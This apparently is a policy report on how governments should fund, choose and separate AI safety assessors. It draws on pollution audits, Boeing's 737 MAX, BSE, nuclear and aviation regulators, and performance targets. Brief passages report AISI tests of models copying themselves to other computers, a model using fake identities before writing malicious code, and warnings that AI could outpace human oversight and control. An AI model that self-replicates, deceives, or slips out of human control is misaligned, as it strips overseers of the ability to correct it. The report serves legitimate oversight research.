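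To score accuracy, the team subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings (a measure of how widely they vary), and averaged the results across pollutants. A score of zero meant the two sets of readings agreed, and a positive score meant the auditor had reported more pollution than the repeat visit found.

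To check audits done under the old arrangement, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants that had stayed under it. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne dust, but 59% did according to the repeat readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

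Across all pollutants, the repeat visits found 55.7% of readings at these plants within the legal limits, while the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new arrangement reduced this excess by 23.4 points, to 5.4, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for that, the reduction was still large, at 19 points.

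Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, were assigned to some plants while being hired directly by others. They reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters had cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which therefore had the most to lose from an accurate report.

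### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that formal safeguards can fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois and California rely heavily on such safeguards: competence requirements, conflict-of-interest rules, a ban on payment by result, and removal from a register. Gujarat's auditors were subject to certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off, and they still reported what their clients wanted. The American rules are more detailed, but they leave auditors with the same main incentive to please the companies that hire them.

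Dependence on developers doesn't mean that AI assessors invent their results. METR doesn't sell cut-price reports, and nonprofit researchers who care about AI risk have strong reasons to look for bad news. If this dependence affects their work, it probably does so earlier, when they agree what to examine and how long to spend on it. The "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators comes from needing access to the next model, which unpaid assessors need as much as paid ones. Government payment would therefore solve only part of the problem if developers still controlled access.

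The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could pay the auditor on the side if there were no repeat visits, and auditors could still win clients by being lenient if they weren't assigned at random. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. A government that copied only the cheapest change would have little reason to expect the same result.

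Checking an AI assessor is also much harder. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise test results beyond the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that broadening a test from a model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation. AISI's two simulations of Astra produced quite different attack rates. If two assessors disagree about a model, one may be careless, or both may have done good work on slightly different questions. A bonus for agreeing with the government's result could lead assessors to copy the government's methods, including its mistakes.

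Random assignment would need adapting too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. AI has a few specialised assessment groups that can't easily replace one another, and developers worry that assessors will carry secrets between rival companies. Government could instead choose from a shortlist of qualified assessors and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest.

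Funding is easier to arrange. The Gujarat trial doesn't show who should pay permanently, because the team raised the money for the central pool itself, but a levy on developers is the obvious source. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its act. The state could add the cost of audits to those fees and choose the auditors itself.

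Pollution fell because plants expected the Gujarat regulator to act on what the auditors reported. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Most AI schemes lack a regulator with this kind of power. Choosing and paying AI assessors better would probably make their reports more accurate, but developers would have less reason to change anything unless a regulator could act on those reports.

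### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a cautionary example of a regulator that delegates heavily. It has long let manufacturers do part of the work of certifying their own aircraft. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected and paid the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw the work of about 1,500 such employees.

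The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and designed it to rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far the system could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The panel found that the certification documents didn't present MCAS as a complete function, and that information about its changes hadn't reached the FAA officials who needed it.

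In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

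Not all the official inquiries blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep using it. The FAA also did poorly on some of the work it didn't delegate. Its own staff decided how much training pilots would need, and Boeing admitted to the Justice Department in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them about MCAS. The staff depended on Boeing for the facts, which made them as vulnerable to deception as the FAA's delegates were to pressure.

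Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a large manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the law penalises companies that interfere with their work. Both ideas would transfer easily to AI. A government could approve each evaluator who works inside a developer, and make it an offence to punish staff for answering that evaluator's questions.

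Boeing's representatives were in a weaker position than METR's staff at Anthropic, because Boeing controlled their salaries and careers. But the FAA had more legal power than any American AI body, since no MAX could carry passengers until the FAA certified it. The FAA approved the aircraft anyway, partly because too few of its own people understood what had changed.

### What government must still do itself

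A government that relies on outside assessors therefore needs testers of its own, though fewer than if it did all the testing. They should repeat a sample of the assessors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, without telling the assessors in advance which ones. Developers update models constantly, so they would have to keep the exact version and settings that the assessor used, and give the government's testers the same access the assessor had. Repeating tests would be expensive. An inquiry like METR's costs about $400,000 in tokens, so the American centre's whole annual budget would pay for 25 and leave nothing for salaries. Government could require developers to supply the computing for free, but it should do so by law and for every assessor, so that no assessor is indebted to a company.

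Its staff must also be able to judge methods. Under California's new law, organisations seeking designation will propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and the Government Operations Agency will have to decide whether these are any good. It can consult outside experts and must convene working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers will know a lot about testing, but they will work for the companies that may hire the assessors. Unless the agency's staff can tell when an engineer's advice is self-serving, the industry could end up setting the standard for its own assessors. The same staff should read assessors' reports without redactions, because otherwise they can't tell whether a company removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

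Removing a bad assessor is hard when there are few replacements. If METR lost its accreditation, Anthropic would lose its only evaluator with full access, and OpenAI would lose one of four. Officials who know that testing will stop if they remove an assessor will find reasons not to do it. A government team that can take over unfinished work makes the threat of removal credible. Requiring developers to get the government's consent before ending an assessment early would also protect good assessors, because an assessor with an unwelcome finding could then finish its work.

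## Whether separating technical testing from policy advice helps

Someone has to turn a test result into a decision, whether civil servants or outside assessors run the test. Some people want testers to report what a model can do and leave the decision to ministers. Others think testers should also advise on what to do, because they understand the test best. There is too little experience with AI evaluation bodies to settle this, but governments have argued about it for decades in food safety, nuclear power, aviation and toxic chemical control.

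### Four kinds of separation

In the mildest form of separation, the same people test and advise but record their findings separately from their advice, so that readers can accept one and reject the other. Governments can also divide the work between teams in one organisation, as Britain does now that AISI and the officials responsible for AI strategy are both in the Cabinet Office. Or they can assign it to separate organisations, each with its own head and budget. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a version of this, in which ministers set limits, AISI supplies evidence and a regulator enforces.

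A publication rule separates findings from decisions without moving any staff. It gives testers the right, or the duty, to publish their findings whatever the minister decides. An organisation chart won't show whether testers have this right. For example, the American centre had its own director and kept testing in the summer of 2026, but it stopped publishing.

One person can also hold both technical and policy roles, as Jade Leung has done by advising the Prime Minister while serving as AISI's chief technology officer.

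### What separation protects and what it can cost

A tester who knows that ministers are about to announce a deal with a developer has a reason to prefer the milder reading of an awkward result. If her job is only to report how often the model succeeded, she has less room to skew the result, and other experts can check it. Separation also leaves decisions about acceptable risk to people voters can remove. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said of AISI's staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be," when he renamed the institute in Munich in February 2025 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

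The main difficulty is that choosing what to test determines which harms the government will have evidence about. In the same speech, Kyle said that AISI would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would instead gain a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* adds that the minister had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. These choices may all have been sensible, but even if AISI ran every test neutrally, they could leave ministers knowing a lot about hacking and little about discrimination.

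It is at least clear who made those choices. Testers also make many smaller choices, such as which attacks to simulate. A strict separation can hide the value judgements in these choices because everyone treats the results as purely technical.

Testers who work at a distance from decision-makers may also produce results that decision-makers can't use. A minister deciding whether hospitals should disconnect some of their systems needs to know which attacks a model makes easier and how soon, and a precise score on a set of hacking puzzles may not tell her. Warnings may also be hard to interpret. AISI found that success rates on its self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but few ministers could say whether 60% is a reason to act. The UK government founded AISI to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI,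 and test scores alone are unlikely to do that.

### The Red Book and its successor

American regulators faced this argument over chemicals in the late 1970s. Critics had attacked their decisions on many substances, including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some thought that agencies shaped the science to justify rules they already wanted. The American Industrial Health Council, a business group, proposed moving the science to a central panel outside the agencies. Congress ordered a study, published in 1983 as the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* and usually called the Red Book.

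The committee compared the agencies' existing arrangements and advised against a radical reorganisation. It thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. Instead, it wanted agencies to separate the work by task, keeping a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, and risk management, which chooses what to do about it. It also wanted them to write the assessment down, make it public and have independent scientists review it before the agency made its decision.

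The committee accepted that assessment involves judgement. It divided the work into four steps: deciding whether a substance causes a given harm, estimating how the harm grows with the dose, estimating how much people are exposed to, and combining these into a description of the risk. Each step has gaps that data can't fill. If a chemical causes tumours in mice at enormous doses, for example, scientists have to assume something about what tiny doses do to people. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies settle them in advance, in written guidelines that apply to every chemical. This would stop assessors from picking an assumption because it gives a convenient answer in a particular case.

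The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took up these ideas quickly, and its history of its work on risk describes them as part of its practice "to this day". The agency had already moved in this direction, since an earlier document on cancer risks had recommended analysing health data independently of the economic impact. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), Warner North, who sat on the 1983 committee, described its four steps as part of a bridge between science and policy. That image fits the committee's proposal better than a wall does.

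By 2009, some of the agency's assessments had gone on for more than a decade, and the finished ones didn't always help anyone choose between the available options. In *Science and Decisions*, another National Research Council committee kept assessment and management distinct but proposed that decision-makers, assessors and affected groups meet at the start. They would agree what the problem was and which options the government might realistically choose, and the assessors would then plan their work to compare those options. Managers could help define the question, but they were not allowed to influence the assessors' findings.

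The two reports carry weight because people with long experience of regulation reached compatible conclusions 26 years apart. But they are expert opinion, and the 1983 committee called its judgements "necessarily subjective". Nobody tested the distinction by running one agency with it and a similar one without it.

### Mad cow disease and the European food agency

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, the kind of arrangement that supporters of separation warn about. In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, what the disease might mean for people. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences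 would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and usually left out the warning. In March 1996 the government announced a probable link between BSE and a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips's public inquiry, which reported in October 2000, was less critical of the ministry than many people had expected. It concluded that the government hadn't lied, and that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers in its handling of BSE. Officials sincerely thought the risk was remote and were so worried about public alarm that they reassured people too much. This weakened the ban that ministers imposed in 1989 on using cattle brains, spinal cords and some other tissues in human food. The ministry let people think of the ban as an extra precaution,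 and slaughterhouses and inspectors enforced it carelessly.

The inquiry also criticised government departments for sometimes asking outside scientific committees to decide policy for them, and the committees for not always explaining their reasoning. Southwood's group, for instance, advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food, but did not properly explain why adults could go on eating it. The inquiry wanted committees to publish their advice with their reasons, and not to play down a risk for fear of causing alarm. Departments, it said, should keep enough experts of their own to question that advice.

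Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone were harsher in *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005). They argued that the ministry had framed the advisers' task and that the advisers had avoided recommending measures they expected it to reject. If so, using outside scientists made things worse, because it gave a political compromise the authority of a scientific finding.

The EU responded in 2002 by creating a separate organisation, the European Food Safety Authority, to assess risks, and left the European Commission and member states to decide what to allow. The Commission had argued in 2000 that giving those decisions to an independent agency would weaken democratic accountability. The authority mostly answers questions from the Commission and others, but it can also start work on its own initiative. The founding law requires it to publish its scientists' opinions, including minority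 opinions, as soon as they adopt them, so the Commission can't suppress an opinion it dislikes.

Britain's Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, advises ministers and also does some enforcement, so it is less purely scientific than the European authority. But its founding act gives it a similar right to publish its advice.

The European authority's separation from policymakers has not ended political fights over its science. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and later that year the European authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The cancer agency relied on published studies and also looked at commercial products containing glyphosate, while the European authority concentrated on the pure chemical and used unpublished studies from manufacturers. More than a million people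 signed a petition that asked, among other things, for regulators to rely on published studies, and in 2019 the EU passed a law to give the public access to the studies companies submit. Separation from policymakers also did not guarantee independence from industry. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that the authority was not managing conflicts of interest adequately.

British cattle cases of BSE peaked in 1992, after the government had banned the feed that spread the disease and eight years before the Food Standards Agency opened, so the new agencies can't be credited with ending the crisis. The crisis is better evidence of what went wrong than of which organisation would have prevented it. Southwood's group stated its uncertainty plainly, but this did little good because the people who relayed the finding had an interest in keeping the public calm.

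### Nuclear power and air accidents

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. Critics said it neglected safety for the sake of promotion. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. It did so partly to end the conflict between the two roles and partly because the oil crisis had made energy research urgent.

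The regulator started work in January 1975, largely with staff from the old commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's practices, even though the split had left it with no formal duty to promote nuclear power.

Japan's nuclear safety agency, by contrast, belonged until 2012 to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary commission found that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan set up a more independent regulator. The American and Japanese cases suggest that separating safety from promotion is worthwhile but insufficient. They are weaker evidence for separating testers from advisers, because the American regulator still assesses reactors and decides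 whether they may run.

Aviation offers a closer parallel. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and manufacturers. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In the 1974 act that removed the board from the department, Congress reasoned that investigators must be free to criticise other agencies and can't do this properly unless they are wholly independent of them.

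An earlier case shows why criticism mattered. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer handle the door through voluntary service bulletins instead of issuing a compulsory order. In March 1974 another DC-10's cargo door blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on the plane died.

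Independence made it easier for the US National Transportation Safety Board to blame the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but didn't give it power to make the FAA act. After a fire aboard an airliner in 1988, the board recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in a common type of cargo hold. The FAA refused, judging that the cost outweighed the benefit. In May 1996, a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed 110 people. The board named the FAA's refusal as part of the probable cause, and the FAA then required the equipment.

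The National Transportation Safety Board, often held up as the model of an independent technical body, regularly gives policy advice. Its reports set out the facts and the probable cause, then recommend what regulators and companies should do. It leaves the weighing of costs to the FAA. The law also requires the Transportation Secretary to answer the board's recommendations to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any of them. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations over its history. That figure counts small and large changes equally, but the record gives little support to the claim that giving advice ruins a technical body's reputation. The board's independence and its lack of power to make the final decision seem to protect its reputation.

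### Whether a clean line exists

Some scholars think these reforms wrongly assume that science can be cleanly separated from policy. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, examined advisory committees at the EPA and the FDA in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that their members never dealt with science alone. They and the agencies negotiated over which questions counted as scientific, and advice carried authority when that negotiation went well. On this view, an agency that insists on a strict line will spend its time fighting over where to draw it, because whoever can label a question "technical" can exclude everyone else from deciding it.

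Philosophers have given a more specific reason. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. In 2000, Heather Douglas used the example of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to argue that values can influence the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. Pathologists looking at slides of rats' livers had to decide whether borderline growths were cancerous, and different experts read the same slides differently.

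AI testers face Douglas's problem whenever they grade a transcript. In AISI's test of Astra, a grader who counted the model's fake identities as part of an attack would report a higher attack rate than one who recorded an attack only once the malicious code appeared. Jeffrey's advice still helps here. Souly and colleagues reported the most severe stage separately from the earlier ones, so readers who care about deception as well as damage can use their own cut-off. But readers can't undo the testers' choice of which situations to simulate.

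In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles an adviser can play. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in its use. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and the likely results of each. Pielke doesn't object to open advocacy, but he worries about advocates who pose as arbiters and claim that the science requires the policy they want. He thinks the first two roles work when people broadly agree on goals and the facts are fairly certain. People disagree about both the goals and the facts of frontier AI, so an evaluation body that only answers factual questions will leave much of the government's problem unaddressed.

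Jasanoff is probably right that nobody can draw the line between science and policy once and for all, but that is no reason for testers to stop marking it. Pointing out a judgement makes it much easier for readers to question, and the Red Book recommended little more than that.

### The trends report and the letter to the Prime Minister

Within a year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has both held back from policy advice and warned openly. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of tests. The government described the report as "not intended to make policy recommendations" in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Computer Weekly noted how careful the institute had been about this in *AI safeguards improving,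 says UK government-backed body*. The government still meant to use the results "to inform policy decisions", according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

AISI still offered some interpretation. It called the direction of the technology "deeply consequential" and thought it plausible that the trend would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. AISI had compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the later model's safeguards. It had also found weaknesses in every system it tested. The ministry's press release reported both findings and added its own interpretation, describing the first as "huge strides". Someone with different concerns could have led with the fact that a skilled team still needed only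 hours to defeat the later model's safeguards. By declining to say what its results meant for policy, AISI left more of the explaining to a ministry that also wanted people to adopt AI.

The letter of 29 November 2026 was much more direct. AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote it to Andy Burnham, who read parts of it to MPs the next day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that they believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The passages Burnham read out contain a forecast and a judgement but no recommendation.

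Some of this rests on measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. But no test measures whether control will fail. The directors had to combine their own view of how good safety methods will become with trends in hacking and in companies' use of AI to build AI, so other experts could accept every measurement and still disagree with the conclusion.

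AISI's directors had good reason to give their warning before the evidence was complete. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, says the letter also made the point that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may appear only after the process has begun. A tester who waits for a finding in that situation will deliver it too late. Southwood's group also warned of a serious danger that it could not measure, but it put the warning after a reassurance. AISI's directors made their warning the main conclusion, and it reached the public almost word for word.

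The government acted quickly, although the letter was only one of several causes. Burnham set up the cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter.

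Reading a technical warning aloud in Parliament also makes it less clear whose judgement it is. The Reuters report in the Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", while the AP story on WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, attributed the same words to Burnham. Publishing the letter let people check whose words they were. But the decision to publish was not AISI's alone. 10 Downing Street reports that the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish the letter, and a prime minister who found the warning inconvenient might not have asked.

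Burnham's office also announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Proposing standards is policy advice by almost any definition. In under a year, AISI had gone from declining to recommend policy to helping write it, with no published rule about when it should do either.

### One test result written three ways

The table uses the hacking trend in the 2025 report to show where judgement enters. It states the trend as a finding, an interpretation and a recommendation. The last two are illustrations, since AISI offered neither in that report.

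| Level | Wording | Judgements it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | In AISI's tests, the length of hacking task that the best models completed half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. It doubled at least every eight months or so. | Which tasks to include, how long a human expert would need for each, how hard to push the model, and why half the time |
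| Interpretation | If this continues, models will complete a full working day's task half the time by about mid-2027. Less skilled criminals will probably be able to carry out longer attacks. | Whether the trend will last, whether test tasks resemble real attacks, and how fast defences will improve |
| Recommendation | The government should require hospitals and water companies to fix serious software flaws within seven days. | How much disruption is worth accepting to prevent how much harm, and who should pay |

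Even the finding depends on a choice of success rate, and that choice matters to policy. A 50% rate is a convenient midpoint for researchers, but a criminal who can try again can manage with a lower one. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Tasks that look too hard at the 50% mark may therefore already be within an attacker's reach. A company that wants a reliable assistant would care about a much higher rate. AISI could inform judgements about both misuse and reliability by publishing the success rate at every task length, as Jeffrey would have advised.

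The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take 24 months at eight months each, giving the table's date of mid-2027, or 15 months at five months each, giving autumn 2026. An official who read the report in December 2025 and extended the eight-month trend would have planned for eight-hour tasks about nine months too late. AISI had described eight months as an upper estimate of the doubling time, and its staff were better placed than anyone in a ministry to explain how much faster progress might be. They could have given a range of dates, with their confidence in each, without recommending any policy.

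Making the recommendation requires knowledge that testers don't have. Fixing software quickly can mean taking hospital systems offline, and AISI has no special insight into how many appointments would be cancelled as a result. A minister could also respond to the same interpretation by delaying the release of some models, paying for better defences or accepting the risk for another year. AISI could usefully compare how much each option would reduce the danger, as Pielke's honest broker would. Hospitals, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Treasury would have to supply the other information needed, and a minister would have to choose.

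### What to separate at an AI evaluation body

The historical cases most strongly support separation by task, backed by a right to publish. Both American committees recommended marking the distinction between the tasks, and the BSE affair shows the danger of letting the people who relay a finding drop its caveats. The cases also support early contact, so ministers should be able to tell AISI what decision they face, and AISI should record that question and publish it with the results. AISI should also fix its grading rules before the test starts, for the reason the Red Book gave about chemicals.

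There is reasonable support for keeping both testing and advice away from people whose job is to promote AI. This would require at least separate teams and a chief technology officer who does not also advise the Prime Minister. The nuclear cases suggest that a separate organisation would be safer, though Three Mile Island shows that staff can carry old attitudes into a new one.

The case for putting testers and advisers in different organisations is weak. The air accident board does technical work and gives advice, and people trust it on both. AISI could copy it by putting recommendations in a separate document, limited to matters its tests bear on. Ministers would have to reply publicly within a fixed time. Ninety days is probably too long when new models arrive every few weeks, and 30 might be more realistic. Ministers should be able to withhold details that would help an attacker, but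 not AISI's conclusion or its confidence in that conclusion.

None of this evidence is strong. Most of these reforms followed a disaster or a scandal, when governments changed laws, staff and budgets together, so nobody can isolate the effect of the separation. Failures are also better documented than successes, because governments don't hold inquiries when findings reach ministers unaltered. AISI could cheaply produce better evidence by giving the same test results to two teams of its own analysts, telling only one team which decision the government preferred, and comparing their interpretations. A consistent difference would show how much knowing the preferred decision changes what testers report, and whether separate teams are worth the trouble.

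## What targets have done to inspectors, examiners and regulators

A testing team that ministers can't silence may still be slow, careless or focused on the wrong dangers. Governments often set performance targets to find out whether the bodies they fund have such problems. They have set them for hospitals, drug reviewers and patent examiners, and in some cases researchers have been able to tell whether the work improved or only the figures did.

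### Why the same target can help or harm

Public bodies often have conflicting aims, and staff may not know which one their superiors will care about next month. A clear target tells them which aim has priority. It also lets outsiders see that a body is failing, and gives managers a reason to change comfortable routines. From 1996 English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some of them managed only about 40%. In 2002–03 the government made the target a key part of a published rating, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives these figures and explains why some of them are unreliable.

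Part of the explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on it. The British government's failed attempt to control inflation in the 1980s by setting targets for the money supply is an example. A number that is a good guide to something people care about becomes a worse guide once rewards depend on it, because people find ways to change the number without changing the thing itself. An inspectorate that makes more visits probably finds more faults. But once its budget depends on the number of visits, its inspectors start making shorter ones.

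Targets can also discourage good performance. Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory manager who greatly exceeded the plan could expect a much harder target the next year. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105% but never by 125%. A fixed target for everyone avoids this problem, but a body that already exceeds it can get worse without missing it. Any target also gives people a reason to neglect whatever it doesn't measure.

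### A worker with two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this neglect in 1991 in what economists call the multitask model. Suppose an inspector has two tasks. She carries out routine inspections, which her employer can count, and she looks for unfamiliar hazards, which her employer can't measure. She spends m hours on the measured task and u hours on the unmeasured one. Her employer pays a fixed salary s, plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of routine inspections. The strain of working, C, depends only on her total hours. Her pay minus the strain is:

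s + b × m − C(m + u)

If an inspector earns a bonus for each extra hour of routine inspections but nothing for an equally tiring hour looking for hazards, she gains by moving time to routine inspections until she no longer looks for hazards at all. This is true however small the bonus is. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary, so without a bonus she still works, doesn't mind how she divides her time, and will do as her employer asks. If routine inspections are worthless to the employer when nobody looks for hazards, the best bonus is therefore zero, even if the employer can count the inspections perfectly.

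This result needs strong assumptions. The two tasks must compete for the same hours, so the result wouldn't apply to an inspector who spots new hazards during routine visits. The employer must have no way to observe the unmeasured work. And the inspector must not care which task she does, apart from the bonus.

Most inspectors probably do care about finding hazards. Suppose an inspector works 40 hours a week, spends u of them looking for hazards, and earns a bonus of b for each hour of measured work. Looking for hazards gives her satisfaction worth k × ln(u), where the natural logarithm means that each extra hour adds less than the one before. She chooses u to maximise b × (40 − u) + k × ln(u). The maximum comes when an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so b = k/u, or u = k/b. Her concern for hazards therefore protects the unmeasured work only when the bonus is small. If k is 20,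 she spends 20 hours a week looking for hazards when the bonus is 1, 10 hours when it is 2, and two hours when it is 10.

A promotion, a bigger budget or the chance to avoid a humiliating headline would have the same effect as a cash bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested keeping strong incentives by giving the measurable tasks to some workers and the unmeasurable ones to others. An incentive for the first group then can't draw time away from the second group's work.

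### Waiting times and ambulances in England

From 2001 the English health department gave local health organisations a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets counted most, including several on waiting times. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published the ratings and could dismiss the managers of organisations that did badly. Organisations that did well gained more freedom to run their own affairs.

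Scotland had a similar health service but didn't adopt this system, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used it as a comparison to estimate how the English targets affected waits for planned hospital treatment. England cut its maximum permitted wait in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. The researchers measured how waits changed in each country between the two years before April 1999 and the four years from April 2000, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, but it assumes that waits would have followed the same trend in both without the targets.

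On this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. The wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. Hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they were not simply keeping people off the list. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same team, found that the targets reduced the proportion of people waiting a long time in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the gap between the countries depended on which data were used.

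Propper and colleagues also checked whether the targets had damaged hospitals' other work. In England, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, a large change when the average was 1.7%. Within England, deaths were no more common at hospitals under greater pressure from the targets. But these hospitals did take more patients off the waiting list. When the share of patients about to exceed the maximum wait rose by one percentage point, temporary suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by almost 3%. The researchers thought this was probably either better management of the lists or too limited to affect patients' health overall. However, they could only measure outcomes for people whom hospitals treated, and some of those removed may never have received hospital treatment.

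Bevan and Hood describe much worse behaviour in the same health service. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In honest records, the number of responses falls unevenly as response times get longer. The corrected records showed a spike at the eight-minute target, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. The target covered only life-threatening calls, and services differed in which calls they classed that way, with the share ranging from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%.

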